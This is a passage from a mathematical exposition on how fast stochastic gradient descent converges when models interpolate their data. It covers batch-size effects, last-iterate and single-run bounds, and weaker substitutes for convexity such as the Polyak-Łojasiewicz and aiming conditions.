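The proof requires F to be strongly convex, but over-parameterised least squares has flat directions, so μ is zero. The proof still works because SGD never moves along these directions. Each step is a multiple of an input x_i, so w_t − w_0 is always a linear combination of the inputs. Exactly one solution also differs from w_0 by a linear combination of the inputs, and it is the solution nearest to w_0. If w* is that solution, the error w_t − w* is always a linear combination of the inputs too. For any such error d, the average of ⟨x_i, d⟩² is at least μ₊‖d‖², where μ₊ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the matrix H = (1/n)·[x_1x_1ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ]. H is the matrix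 of second derivatives of F, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of F along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest is β̄. Every step of the proof then holds with μ₊ in place of μ.

For example, suppose we add a third weight that neither of the two agreeing equations uses. The inputs become (1, 0, 0) and (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), and the solutions are (1, −1, s) for any s. SGD converges to (1, −1, 5) if it starts at (0, 0, 5), and to (1, −1, 0), the solution with the smallest norm, if it starts at the origin. The eigenvalues of H are 0.854, 0.146 and 0. The guaranteed factor per step depends on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, so it is still 1 − 0.146 = 0.854.

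Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, reach the same conclusion from an exact identity. Let r = ⟨x_i, w_t⟩ − y_i be the error on the drawn example before the step. For every w* that fits all the data,

‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² = ‖w_t − w*‖² − η(2 − η‖x_i‖²)r²

The last term does not contain w*, so each step changes the squared distance to every solution by the same amount, and the solution nearest at the start stays nearest throughout. If SGD converges to a solution, its distance to that solution goes to zero, so that solution must be the one nearest the starting point. The identity holds for each run, without averaging over the random draws, and the distance never increases when η is below 2/‖x_i‖².

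However, the rate guaranteed with μ₊ is slow when n is large. The eigenvalues of H add up to the average of ‖x_i‖², which is at most β. If the n inputs are linearly independent, n of the eigenvalues are non-zero, so the smallest of these is at most β/n and the condition number β/μ₊ is at least n. The guarantee therefore requires at least n·log(1/ε) steps, or about nine passes through the data for ε = 10⁻⁴, and usually many more.

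The case of a million examples and κ = 100 is therefore possible only for a model with at most 100 weights. In the over-parameterised case, SAG's gradient count, (κ + n)·log(1/ε), is at most twice SGD's. SGD still avoids storing SAG's table of gradients, but it no longer needs thousands of times fewer gradients. Katyusha, a variance-reduced method with momentum, needs on the order of n + √(nκ) steps, ignoring the logarithm, which is fewer than κ when κ is much larger than n. SGD keeps its advantage over full gradient descent because that advantage depends on nβ̄/β and not on μ₊.

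### How large a batch helps

Averaging the gradients of m random examples reduces the noise, which allows longer steps. Ma and colleagues work out how much longer. If g is the average of m gradients, drawn independently with replacement, then

E‖g‖² = (1/m)·E‖∇f_i(w)‖² + (1 − 1/m)·‖∇F(w)‖²

because the inner product of two independently drawn gradients averages to ‖∇F(w)‖². The key inequality applies to both parts, with constant β for the component losses and β̄ for F. Together they give

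E‖g‖² ≤ 2β_m(F(w) − F(w*)), where β_m = (β + β̄(m − 1))/m

The rest of the proof is the same, with β_m in place of β. The best step size is 1/β_m, which equals m/(β + β̄(m − 1)), and the squared distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − μ/β_m per step. As m grows, β_m falls from β towards β̄, the constant for full gradient descent.

While β̄(m − 1) is small compared with β, doubling the batch nearly doubles the step size and halves the number of steps. Once it is much larger than β, the step size is close to its limit of 1/β̄, and adding examples barely reduces the number of steps. Ma and colleagues place the change at the critical batch size m* = β/β̄ + 1, where β̄(m − 1) equals β.

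For squared loss, following each eigenvalue of H separately gives a sharper result. The table uses β/β̄ = 100 and a very small μ.

| Batch size m | Steps saved, general bound | Steps saved, squared loss | Total gradients relative to m = 1, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 1× | 1 |
| 10 | 9.2× | 10× | 1 |
| 101 (critical) | 50.5× | 101× | 1 |
| 1,000 | 91× | 331× | 3 |
| 10,000 | 99× | 392× | 25 |

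For squared loss, increasing the batch size up to m* reduces the number of steps almost exactly in proportion. Increasing it beyond m* can reduce the number of steps by at most another factor of 4. Ma and colleagues also prove that a batch of one minimises the total number of component gradients, although any batch size up to m* needs nearly as few. A larger batch therefore makes sense only if the hardware can compute its gradients in parallel.

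The ratio β/β̄ depends on how similar the examples are. If they are nearly the same, β̄ ≈ β and m* is about 2, since a second copy of the same gradient adds no information. If the inputs are perpendicular and of equal length, β̄ = β/n and m* is n + 1, so larger batches help up to the full data set. *Fast Convergence for Stochastic and Distributed Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Limit* (Mitra, 2018) confirms this with an exact calculation for a variant in which each example enters the batch independently with probability m/n. For perpendicular unit inputs, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − m/n per step, and the total number of gradients needed to reach a given accuracy falls as m grows. Large batches stop helping early only when the inputs are strongly correlated, so that a few large eigenvalues dominate H.

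Practitioners who double the batch size when training neural networks often double the step size as well, while the usual analysis of gradient variance suggests multiplying it by √2. With a shared minimiser, the step size below the critical batch size is m/β, which is proportional to the batch size m, as in the practitioners' rule. Ma and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the rule in networks, provided that early training has already brought the weights close to an interpolating minimum, which their proofs don't establish.

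### Tests with kernel models

Ma and colleagues tested the predictions on kernel regression. A kernel model predicts with a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and each training input, as measured by a kernel function such as the Gaussian. Kernel regression is linear regression on a very long list of features computed from the input, so the squared-loss theory applies directly. There are enough features for the model to fit any set of distinct training points, and β and β̄ are easy to compute.

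The experiments trained on 10,000 examples at a time from MNIST and from two speech data sets, TIMIT and HINT-S. The step-size formula replaced the smallest eigenvalue, which is hard to estimate, with its upper bound β/n. Doubling the resulting step size consistently made training diverge, so it was within a factor of 2 of the best step size.

| Data and kernel | β | β̄ | Critical batch m* | n/m* |
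|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Gaussian | 1 | 0.15 | 8 | 1,250 |
| TIMIT, Gaussian | 1 | 0.054 | 20 | 500 |
| HINT-S, Laplace with EigenPro | 0.6 | 0.012 | 52 | 190 |

The training curves matched the theory. Per step, SGD with batches larger than m* but far smaller than the data set converged almost identically to full gradient descent. Per pass through the data, a batch size of one reached the lowest training error, m* came close, and much larger batches needed far more computation.

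The last column approximates the saving over full gradient descent, since a step with batch m* makes nearly as much progress as a full step and needs n/m* times fewer gradients. SGD may need up to 4 times as many steps, so the saving on these 10,000 examples is a factor of between about 50 and 1,250. The thousandfold advantage that Ma and colleagues claim for realistic settings therefore requires more data. The saving grows in proportion to n because m* hardly depends on n, and at about 210,000 examples it would exceed 1,000 in all three settings even with the factor of 4. Belkin gives a saving of about 10,000 for a Gaussian kernel with a critical batch of 8, which corresponds to roughly 80,000 examples.

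These savings are measured in gradients computed, but a graphics processor can compute hundreds of gradients at once, so a critical batch of 8 leaves most of its capacity unused. Ma and Belkin's EigenPro method modifies the kernel to lower its largest eigenvalues without changing the final solution, which reduces β̄ and raises the critical batch. On HINT-S, the critical batch was 4 with a Gaussian kernel and 52 with the modified Laplace kernel, although part of the difference may come from switching from Gaussian to Laplace.

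The two HINT-S models also show the effects of β̄ and μ₊ separately. The Gaussian model approached interpolation far more slowly than the Laplace model, but Ma and colleagues found that the relative efficiency of different batch sizes was very similar for both. This agrees with the theory, in which the gain from larger batches depends almost entirely on β/β̄ and the overall speed depends on the smallest eigenvalue.

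That eigenvalue can be so small that the factor 1 − μ₊/β guarantees almost no decrease over a run of realistic length. The loss can still fall quickly. For squared loss, the average error along a direction with curvature λ shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, so the steep directions converge first. The flat directions take longer, but an error of size d along one of them adds only ½λd² to the loss.

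## What a shared minimiser gives without strong convexity

Flat directions can add only a limited amount to the loss. In full gradient descent on a squared loss, an initial error of size d along a direction with curvature λ contributes ½λ(1 − ηλ)^(2T)·d² to the loss after T steps. This is negligible when λ is large, because of the power, and when λ is tiny, because of the factor λ. The worst case is λ = 1/(η(2T + 1)), where the contribution is about d²/(11ηT). The loss therefore falls at least as fast as 1/T, however small the smallest curvature is. SGD achieves the same rate on any smooth convex losses that share a minimiser, despite the sampling noise.

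### A short proof of the 1/T rate

The proof uses a slightly stronger form of convexity. If f_i is convex, smooth with constant β and smallest at w*, then

⟨∇f_i(w), w − w*⟩ ≥ f_i(w) − f_i(w*) + ‖∇f_i(w)‖²/(2β)

Convexity alone gives this without the last term. The last term comes from applying the previous section's bowl argument to the function f_i(v) − ⟨∇f_i(w), v⟩, which has its minimum at v = w. Substituting the inequality into the expansion of the squared distance gives, for whichever example SGD draws,

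‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η(f_i(w_t) − f_i(w*)) − η(1/β − η)‖∇f_i(w_t)‖²

For η up to 1/β the last term only helps, so we can drop it. Averaging over the draw turns f_i into F. Adding up over T steps, as in the proof of the 1/√T rate, then gives, with D = ‖w_0 − w*‖,

(1/T) · Σ E[F(w_t) − F(w*)] ≤ D²/(2ηT)

where the sum runs over the first T weight vectors. By convexity, the loss at their average w̄_T is no larger. With η = 1/β the bound is βD²/(2T).

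The proof uses interpolation, meaning that the same w* minimises every f_i. Unlike the proof of the linear rate, it needs each f_i to be convex, but it does not use μ.

### Why the rate is not linear

Suppose there is only one weight w and every component loss is ½λw², with λ = 1/(ηT). The losses share the minimiser 0, and because they are identical there is no sampling noise. Each step multiplies w by 1 − 1/T, so after T steps w is still about 37% of w_0. The loss is about 0.07·D²/(ηT) at the final iterate and 0.2·D²/(ηT) at the average iterate, while the upper bound is 0.5·D²/(ηT).

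This function changes with T, as in the earlier lower bounds. A bound that depends only on β, η, D and T must hold for all such functions, so it cannot fall faster than 1/T. *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Teng and Zhang, 2023) proves a lower bound of order 1/(ηT) for the averaged weights of constant-step SGD when the losses share a minimiser.

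SGD can also converge sublinearly on a single fixed function, however long it runs. If every f_i equals w⁴/4 near zero, the curvature vanishes at the minimum and the loss falls like 1/(16η²T²), which is faster than 1/T but still sublinear. Higher powers of w bring the rate as close to 1/T as one likes.

A shared minimiser and strong convexity therefore each contribute separately to the speed of SGD:

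| Loss gap after T steps | Component losses disagree at w* | Component losses share a minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| F convex | 1/√T | 1/T |
| F strongly convex | 1/T | exp(−T/κ) |

### Models that almost fit their data

Real models rarely fit every example exactly, so σ*² is usually small but not zero. The convex bound from the section on slow rates, D²/(ηT) + 2ησ*² for η up to 1/(4β), covers this case. If η is the smaller of 1/(4β) and D/(σ*√(2T)), it becomes

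E[F(w̄_T) − F(w*)] ≤ 4βD²/T + 2√2·σ*D/√T

The first term is the rate with a shared minimiser, and the second is the ordinary slow rate. They are equal when T = 2(βD/σ*)². If σ* is 1% of βD, this takes 20,000 steps, and until then SGD improves almost as if the model could fit every example.

For losses that are never negative, σ*² is at most 2βF(w*), by the inequality that bounds a squared gradient by the loss. At the crossover both terms equal 2σ*²/β, which is at most 4F(w*). So the slow rate takes over only once the loss gap is within a few multiples of F(w*), the training loss that remains at the best weights. Nathan Srebro, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari proved a bound of this kind in 2010, with this remaining loss in place of σ*.

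This choice of η depends on T, σ* and D, which practitioners don't know in advance. A constant step of 1/(4β) depends only on β and leaves a noise term of σ*²/(2β), which is at most F(w*). The expected loss at the averaged weights is then at most 2F(w*) + 4βD²/T. If the best possible training loss is 10⁻⁶, SGD with a constant step reaches about 2·10⁻⁶ at a 1/T rate.

### The last iterate

These bounds all apply to the average of the weights, but practitioners normally keep the final weights. The proof bounds the sum of the losses over the run but doesn't show how that sum is spread over the steps. If the expected loss never rose, its final value would be at most its average, but it can rise even when all the individual losses share a minimiser.

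For example, let nine of ten examples have input (0, 1) and the tenth have input (1/√2, 1/√2), all with label 0. At w = (1, 0) the model fits the nine exactly, and the average loss is 0.025. With η = 1, SGD draws the tenth example with probability 1/10 and moves to (½, −½), which fits the tenth but no longer fits the other nine. The average loss there is 0.1125, so the expected loss after one step is 0.034, about a third higher.

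A step size of order 1/(β log T) avoids most of this trouble, and the near-optimal guarantee from the first section, proved in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, holds for the last iterate at such steps. But the Kaczmarz method corresponds to a step of exactly 1/β, as does training a model on a series of regression tasks by fitting each one completely before starting the next. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, proved that fitting a whole task is equivalent to a single SGD step on a modified loss. They also proved a rate of T^(−1/4) for least squares, the first at this step size that does not depend on the dimension or the condition number. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* improved this to T^(−1/2) and extended it to all smooth convex losses.

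For quadratic losses, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, April 2026) proved a rate of T^(−3/4). Dereziński and Dong reduced the problem by hand to an elementary inequality, which ChatGPT then proved. This reduction could not have given a rate faster than about T^(−0.753). *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, June 2026) proved the optimal rate of 1/T using a different inequality. Gemini had suggested that inequality, citing a theorem that is not in the paper it referred to, and ChatGPT proved it.

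In October, Schliserman and Koren (2026) proved a rate of log³T/T for all smooth convex losses and every constant step size below 2/β, in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this rate reaches an error of 10⁻³ in 1,000 steps, while the three rates before it take 10¹², 10⁶ and 10⁴ steps respectively.

### Deleting updates from a run

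The June and October proofs both compare SGD with copies of itself that skip some updates. In the simplest case, least squares with unit-length inputs and η = 1, each step lowers the expected squared distance to w* by twice the current loss. We can therefore bound the loss after T steps by showing that the next step lowers the expected squared distance only a little.

If one update is deleted from a run of T + 1 SGD steps, the remaining T updates produce weights with the same distribution as w_T, because the draws are independent. The expected drop in squared distance at step T + 1 therefore equals the effect of deleting one update, averaged over the T + 1 choices. Dereziński and Dong prove that these T + 1 effects sum to at most 3D², however long the run. Their average is therefore at most 3D²/(T + 1), and the loss is at most half of that.

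The effects add up so neatly because each step on a quadratic loss multiplies the error w_t − w* by a fixed matrix. For general convex losses, Schliserman and Koren instead delete a whole block of h consecutive updates. Let g_s be the root-mean-square size of the gradient that SGD uses at step s. They show that g at the end of the run cannot be much larger than it is on average over the run:

1. The copy skips h updates after some early step r, and from then on it uses the same examples as the original run. It is distributed like the original run h steps earlier, so its typical gradient at step s has size g_{s−h}.
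2. A gradient step on the same smooth convex loss never moves two points further apart, and it moves them closer whenever their gradients differ. The differences between the gradients of the two runs, squared and added up over all later steps, are therefore at most a constant times the squared distance between the runs when the copy starts.
3. That squared distance is the distance SGD covered during the h deleted steps. On average it is at most a constant times h times the loss gap at step r. If r is the best step in the first quarter of the run, this gap is of order 1/T by the averaging bound.

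These facts limit how much g can differ, on average, between steps h apart. Schliserman and Koren apply them with h = 1, 2, 4 and so on, comparing the last gradient with the average of the last two, then the last four, until the average covers a large part of the run. This takes about log₂T comparisons, while earlier proofs compared the last iterate with a number of past iterates that grew like a power of T. Adding up the comparisons introduces a factor of log²T, and converting from gradients to losses introduces another logarithmic factor.

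The theorem's constant is large: at η = 1/β the bound is 1056·βD²·log³(eT)/T. The distance to w* never grows, so the loss gap never exceeds βD²/2, and the theorem's bound is smaller than this only after about 11 million steps. For quadratics, the same technique gives 9βD²/(2T) with no logarithm. Schliserman and Koren leave open whether general smooth losses need the logarithms. Non-smooth losses do need them when the step sizes do not depend on T, but the known examples that show this rely on the lack of smoothness.

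The October theorem also matters for models that almost fit their data. At η = 1/β, the noise term in the earlier last-iterate bound grew like √T·σ*²/β, so the theory allowed the final weights to get worse with longer training. Schliserman and Koren reduce this growth to log³T.

### What holds for a single run

The bounds so far hold on average over the random draws, but people often train a large model only once. By Markov's inequality, the loss gap in a single run exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. For a failure probability of one in a thousand, the bound βD²/(2T) becomes 500·βD²/T.

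Galli and colleagues prove a much better bound for the averaged weights. With η = 1/β, a single run satisfies

F(w̄_T) − F(w*) ≤ (1 + (4/3)·log(1/δ)) · βD²/T

with probability at least 1 − δ. For one in a thousand, the factor in front of βD²/T is about 10. Their proof uses the fact that the one-step inequality above holds for every draw, not only on average. The distance to w* never increases in any run, so no sampled loss can exceed its minimum by more than βD²/2. It also follows that the variance of the sampled loss gaps is at most βD²/2 times the current gap, so chance matters less as the loss falls. Without this, random fluctuations would contribute an error of order 1/√T.

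Under strong convexity, single runs can differ greatly from the average. Suppose that SGD draws the loss ½βw² with probability 1/κ and otherwise draws a loss that is zero everywhere. Both losses share the minimiser 0, and the condition number of F, taken as the ratio of β to the curvature of F, is κ. With η = 1/β, w stays at its starting value until SGD first draws ½βw², and that step takes it to 0 exactly. For κ = 100, the average loss after 460 steps is about 1% of its starting value, but no single run has that loss, because about 99% of runs have reached zero and the other 1% are still at the start.

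Galli and colleagues use such "lazy" runs to prove a lower bound that holds for every step-size rule. It rules out any guarantee that falls exponentially in T and grows only like a power of log(1/δ) for all T and δ. Their matching upper bound, for η = 1/β, is

F(w_T) − F(w*) ≤ (βD²/2) · (exp(−T/κ)/δ)^p

for any p between 0 and 1. Choosing p = 1 requires the fewest steps for a given accuracy, and it amounts to applying Markov's inequality to the average. Certainty about a single run then costs an extra κ·log(1/δ) steps, or about 7κ for a failure probability of one in a thousand. The lazy example needs this many as well.

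### When a linear rate is worthless

For a badly conditioned problem, the 1/T bound can be far more useful than the linear one. The linear bound on the loss gap is (β̄D²/2)·exp(−T/κ), and the 1/T bound is (βD²/2)/T. Suppose β̄ is close to β, so that both start from about the same value. With κ = 10⁶ and T = 10⁴, exp(−T/κ) is about 0.99, so the linear bound guarantees a reduction of only 1%, while the 1/T bound guarantees a reduction by a factor of 10,000. The linear bound becomes smaller only after about 16.6 million steps, when both have fallen to about 6·10⁻⁸ of the starting value.

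In 2015, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt presented their work on linear rates under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, a weaker substitute for strong convexity. In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), they credit Francis Bach with pointing out at the time that the condition's constant μ may be so small that the linear rate is slower than the sublinear one for any reasonable number of steps.

In over-parameterised least squares, the condition number κ = β/μ₊ is at least n when the inputs are linearly independent. After one pass through a million examples, the factor exp(−T/κ) is therefore still at least 0.37, while 1/T has fallen to one millionth. A fast drop in loss during the first few passes may come entirely from the 1/T rate, and a theorem with a log(1/ε) step count explains it only if κ is small compared with the number of steps in the run.

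## Substitutes for convexity and the SGD rate each one allows

The linear rates so far relied on strong convexity, at least in the directions in which SGD moves. The loss of a nonlinear model usually lacks even that. Suppose a model with two weights outputs w₂ − w₁² on its only training example, whose label is 0. The squared loss ½(w₂ − w₁²)² is zero everywhere on the parabola w₂ = w₁², which includes the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Halfway between them, at (0, 1), the loss is ½, but a convex function is never higher between two minimisers than at them. The loss is also positive between any two other points of the parabola, however close, so it is not convex on any ball around any minimiser.

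Convergence proofs for such losses replace convexity with a weaker inequality. The choice of inequality hardly matters for full gradient descent, but it can change the guaranteed speed of SGD by a factor of a thousand.

### Five weaker conditions

Let F* be the minimum value of F and w_p the minimiser nearest to w. Each condition must hold for every w. The last column gives the best constant, rounded down, for the one-weight function F(w) = w² + 3 sin²(w). This function curves downwards around w = π/2, so it is not convex, but its only stationary point is its minimum at 0.

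| Condition | Formula | Constant for w² + 3 sin²(w) |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted secant inequality | ⟨∇F(w), w − w_p⟩ ≥ μ‖w − w_p‖² | μ = 0.69 |
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) | ½‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ μ(F(w) − F*) | μ = 0.17 |
| Quadratic growth | F(w) − F* ≥ (μ/2)‖w − w_p‖² | μ = 2 |
| Quasar-convexity | ⟨∇F(w), w − w*⟩ ≥ ζ(F(w) − F*) for one fixed minimiser w* | ζ = 0.49 |
| Aiming | ⟨∇F(w), w − w_p⟩ ≥ θ(F(w) − F*) | θ = 0.49 |

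Under the PL condition, the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. The condition does not involve the position of any minimiser, so it is convenient when there are many. Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz each published it in 1963. Karimi and colleagues gave it its present name in 2016, after asking which assumption yields the simplest proof that gradient descent converges linearly on least squares.

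Quadratic growth bounds the loss from below but does not constrain the gradient, while the other three conditions concern the gradient's direction. Under the restricted secant inequality, a small step against the gradient brings w closer to its nearest minimiser, and the component of the gradient pointing away from that minimiser is at least proportional to the distance. Under quasar-convexity and aiming, that component multiplied by the distance is at least proportional to the loss gap. Every convex function satisfies both with constant 1, and Gower, Sebbouh and Loizou (2021), in *SGD for Structured Nonconvex Functions*, treat smaller values of the quasar-convexity constant ζ as a sign of stronger non-convexity. Quasar-convexity uses the same minimiser w* for every w, while the aiming condition of Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Aiming towards the minimizers*, uses the nearest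 one, which can change as w moves. The two conditions are the same when there is a single minimiser, as in the table's example.

In the table, the same function has μ = 0.17 under PL and μ = 2 under quadratic growth, so its condition number depends on which condition defines μ.

### Which condition implies which

In their 2026 retrospective, Karimi and colleagues give this order for functions with a smooth gradient:

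strong convexity ⇒ restricted secant inequality ⇒ PL ⇒ quadratic growth

Their 2016 paper contained these implications but did not settle which of them also hold in reverse. With help from Gemini, they have now found counterexamples showing that none of the three does. They also show that the restricted secant inequality is equivalent to *strong quasar-convexity*, which adds a term (μ/2)‖w − w_p‖² to the inequality for the gradient. PL is equivalent to an older condition called the error bound, ‖∇F(w)‖ ≥ μ‖w − w_p‖. The constants can change from one condition to the next.

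Strong convexity implies the restricted secant inequality because it makes ⟨∇F(w), w − w_p⟩ at least the loss gap plus (μ/2)‖w − w_p‖², and the gap is itself at least (μ/2)‖w − w_p‖². For smooth F, that inequality implies PL. An inner product is at most the product of the lengths, so the restricted secant inequality gives ‖∇F(w)‖ ≥ μ‖w − w_p‖. Smoothness caps the loss gap at (β̄/2)‖w − w_p‖², so PL holds with constant μ²/β̄.

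PL implies quadratic growth with the same μ. The proof uses the square root of the loss gap, √(F − F*), whose gradient has length ‖∇F‖/(2√(F − F*)). Under PL this length is at least √(μ/2), so the steepest descent path from w lowers √(F − F*) by at least √(μ/2) per unit of length. The path therefore reaches a minimiser within a length of √(2(F(w) − F*)/μ), and the nearest minimiser is at most that far from w. Squaring this bound on the distance gives quadratic growth.

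The counterexamples show what each weaker condition permits:

- The function w² + 3 sin²(w) satisfies the restricted secant inequality but is not convex.
- In polar coordinates, F(r, φ) = r²(1 + ½ sin(φ − 10 log r)) has spiral valleys that wind into its only minimiser, the origin. It satisfies PL with μ of about 0.01. At the point (0.98, −0.20), however, ⟨∇F(w), w⟩ is about −3.1, so a small step against the gradient moves away from the origin. Gradient descent still converges at a linear rate by following the valleys. Karimi and colleagues call this the "toilet flush" function.
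- The function with derivative w(w − 2)²/(w² + 1) and minimum value 0 at w = 0 satisfies quadratic growth with μ = 0.19. Its derivative also vanishes at w = 2, where the loss is 0.84. Gradient descent that starts at 3 with a small step size creeps towards 2 and never gets past it.

Quadratic growth is the only condition in this chain that doesn't guarantee that gradient descent converges linearly to a global minimum. For smooth convex functions it does guarantee this, because it is then equivalent to the restricted secant inequality and PL. Rebjock and Boumal (2023) prove in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* that the error bound, PL and quadratic growth are also equivalent near a local minimum of any function with continuous second derivatives. The third example can therefore fail PL only away from its minimum, as it does at w = 2.

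Quasar-convexity and aiming do not fit into the chain. The function w⁴ is convex, so it satisfies both, but it fails PL because its gradient vanishes too quickly near 0. The spiral function satisfies PL but not aiming. A smooth function that satisfies both aiming and quadratic growth also satisfies the restricted secant inequality with constant θμ/2. Conversely, the restricted secant inequality implies aiming with θ = 2μ/β̄. This θ can be very small, which affects the speed of SGD.

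### Gradient descent under PL

Under PL, the proof for full gradient descent takes two lines. A step of size 1/β̄ lowers a smooth F by at least ‖∇F(w_t)‖²/(2β̄), as in the bowl argument for a single component loss. PL puts ½‖∇F(w_t)‖² at no less than μ(F(w_t) − F*), so

F(w_{t+1}) − F* ≤ (1 − μ/β̄)(F(w_t) − F*)

After T steps the gap is at most exp(−T/κ̄) times its starting value, where κ̄ = β̄/μ and μ is now the PL constant. This is the same rate as for strongly convex functions, but it does not require convexity or a unique minimiser.

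For a gradient step of size 1/β̄ from any point to shrink the gap by at least a fixed fraction c, the PL condition must hold. Smoothness means that one such step can lower F by at most 3‖∇F‖²/(2β̄). This decrease must be at least c times the gap, so ½‖∇F‖² is at least (β̄c/3) times the gap, which is the PL condition.

Momentum methods, which add part of the previous movement to each step, replace κ̄ with √κ̄ in the number of steps on strongly convex functions. Under PL, however, no method that uses only gradients can improve on gradient descent by more than a constant factor, according to a 2023 lower bound by Yue, Fang and Lin. *Acceleration for Polyak–Łojasiewicz Functions with a Gradient Aiming Condition* (Hermant, 2026) shows that the function behind this bound is also strongly quasar-convex, so assuming that stronger condition does not restore the improvement.

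### SGD under PL with a shared minimiser

Bassily, Belkin and Ma (2018), in *On exponential convergence of SGD in non-convex over-parametrized learning*, extended the argument to SGD. Since SGD steps along ∇f_i instead of ∇F, smoothness of F gives

F(w_{t+1}) ≤ F(w_t) − η⟨∇F(w_t), ∇f_i(w_t)⟩ + (β̄η²/2)‖∇f_i(w_t)‖²

On average over the draw, the inner product is ‖∇F(w_t)‖², which PL puts at no less than 2μ(F(w_t) − F*). With a shared minimiser, the average of ‖∇f_i(w_t)‖² is again at most 2β(F(w_t) − F*), since that bound never needed convexity. Substituting both gives

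E[F(w_{t+1}) − F*] ≤ (1 − 2μη + ββ̄η²)(F(w_t) − F*)

The factor is smallest at η = μ/(ββ̄), where it equals 1 − μ²/(ββ̄), or 1 − 1/(κκ̄). After T steps the expected gap is at most exp(−T/(κκ̄)) times its starting value. The rate is linear, but the number of steps needed is proportional to κκ̄ instead of κ. With κ = κ̄ = 1,000, the bound takes a million steps to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7), and the step size is 1/(1000β), a thousand times smaller than in the strongly convex case.

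The proof under PL needs a small step because it guarantees little progress relative to the noise. It follows the loss, and the guaranteed progress is only 2μη times the gap, while the noise can push the weights in the steepest direction of F and raise the loss by up to ββ̄η² times the gap. The proof with strong convexity follows the squared distance to w* instead. Its progress has no factor μ, so it balances the noise at a step size of order 1/β.

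Two convex losses show this effect. Let f_1(w) = ½(10w₁ + w₂)² and f_2(w) = ½(10w₁ − w₂)². Their average is ½(100w₁² + w₂²), the long valley from the first section, with β̄ = 100 and μ = 1. Each component has β = 101. At the point (0, 1) the loss is 0.5, and the component gradients are (10, 1) and (−10, 1). A step of size 1/β on either component raises the loss to about 0.98, a factor of 1.96, close to the 1.97 allowed by the bound above. But the squared distance to the minimiser falls from 1 to 100/101, exactly the factor given by the strongly convex theorem. SGD with step size 1/β therefore converges quickly on this function, although the loss can rise along the way. A proof that requires the expected loss to fall at every step must use a much smaller step size.

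Larger batches reduce the noise and allow longer steps. The one-step bound of Bassily and colleagues also covers batches of m examples, and minimising it over η gives a guarantee of κ̄(κ + m − 1)/m steps per factor of e. With κ = κ̄ = 1,000, a batch of 1,000 cuts the million steps to about 2,000 but doubles the total number of component gradients. Under strong convexity with β = β̄, the critical batch size was only 2. Large batches appear much more useful under PL only because the guarantee for small batches is so weak.

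### The strong growth condition

Vaswani and colleagues avoid a step size that depends on μ by assuming more about the noise. Their *strong growth condition* bounds the component gradients by the full gradient:

E‖∇f_i(w)‖² ≤ ρ‖∇F(w)‖² for every w

According to *Faster Convergence of Stochastic Accelerated Gradient Descent under Interpolation* (Mishkin, Pilanci and Schmidt, 2024), Polyak used the strong growth condition in 1987 under the name "relative random noise". Under this condition, every component gradient is zero wherever the full gradient is zero. The weak growth condition used in the proof of the linear rate only bounds the component gradients by the loss gap.

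With strong growth, the expected loss after a step is at most F(w_t) − η(1 − ηρβ̄/2)‖∇F(w_t)‖². At η = 1/(ρβ̄) the guaranteed decrease is ‖∇F(w_t)‖²/(2ρβ̄), which is the guaranteed decrease for gradient descent divided by ρ. Under PL, the expected gap F(w_t) − F* is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − 1/(ρκ̄) at each step. Even without PL, the smallest expected squared gradient norm over T steps is at most 2ρβ̄(F(w_0) − F*)/T.

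If ρ were a small constant, SGD would need about as many steps as gradient descent. But a shared minimiser and PL guarantee only that ρ is at most κ, because

E‖∇f_i(w)‖² ≤ 2β(F(w) − F*) ≤ (β/μ)‖∇F(w)‖²

With ρ = κ, the rate is again exp(−T/(κκ̄)). The two-loss example attains ρ = κ = 101. At (0, 1), the average squared length of its component gradients is 101, while the full gradient, (0, 1), has squared length 1. The component gradients point in nearly opposite directions, so they largely cancel when averaged.

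Liu and colleagues consider component losses of the form ½ times the squared distance from w to the surface where the model fits example i. Each loss satisfies ‖∇f_i(w)‖² = 2f_i(w), so the average squared component gradient is 2F(w). The strong growth condition then becomes ½‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ F(w)/ρ, which is PL with μ = 1/ρ. Least squares with unit-length inputs has this form, with planes as the surfaces and β = 1, so the smallest possible ρ is the condition number κ. The ratio of the two sides grew as they trained a network on MNIST.

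The size of ρ also matters for momentum. For strongly convex functions, Vaswani and colleagues prove that SGD with Nesterov momentum needs about ρ√κ̄ steps to reduce the error by a factor of e. When ρ is small, this is fewer than the κ steps plain SGD needs, but when ρ = κ = κ̄ = 1,000, it is about 32,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for plain SGD.

### Aiming removes the extra factor

Liu and colleagues return to the distance and measure it to the whole set of minimisers. They assume a shared minimiser, smooth component losses with minimum value zero, quadratic growth and aiming. Let d_t be the distance from w_t to the nearest minimiser w_p. After one step, the nearest minimiser may be a different one, but it is at most as far away as the old w_p. So

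E[d_{t+1}²] ≤ E‖w_{t+1} − w_p‖² = d_t² − 2η⟨∇F(w_t), w_t − w_p⟩ + η²E‖∇f_i(w_t)‖²

Aiming bounds the inner product below by θF(w_t), and smoothness with a shared minimiser bounds the last average by 2βF(w_t). This leaves

E[d_{t+1}²] ≤ d_t² − 2η(θ − ηβ)F(w_t)

For η below θ/β, the last term is a decrease, and quadratic growth puts F(w_t) at no less than (μ/2)d_t². The result is

E[d_{t+1}²] ≤ (1 − μη(θ − ηβ)) d_t²

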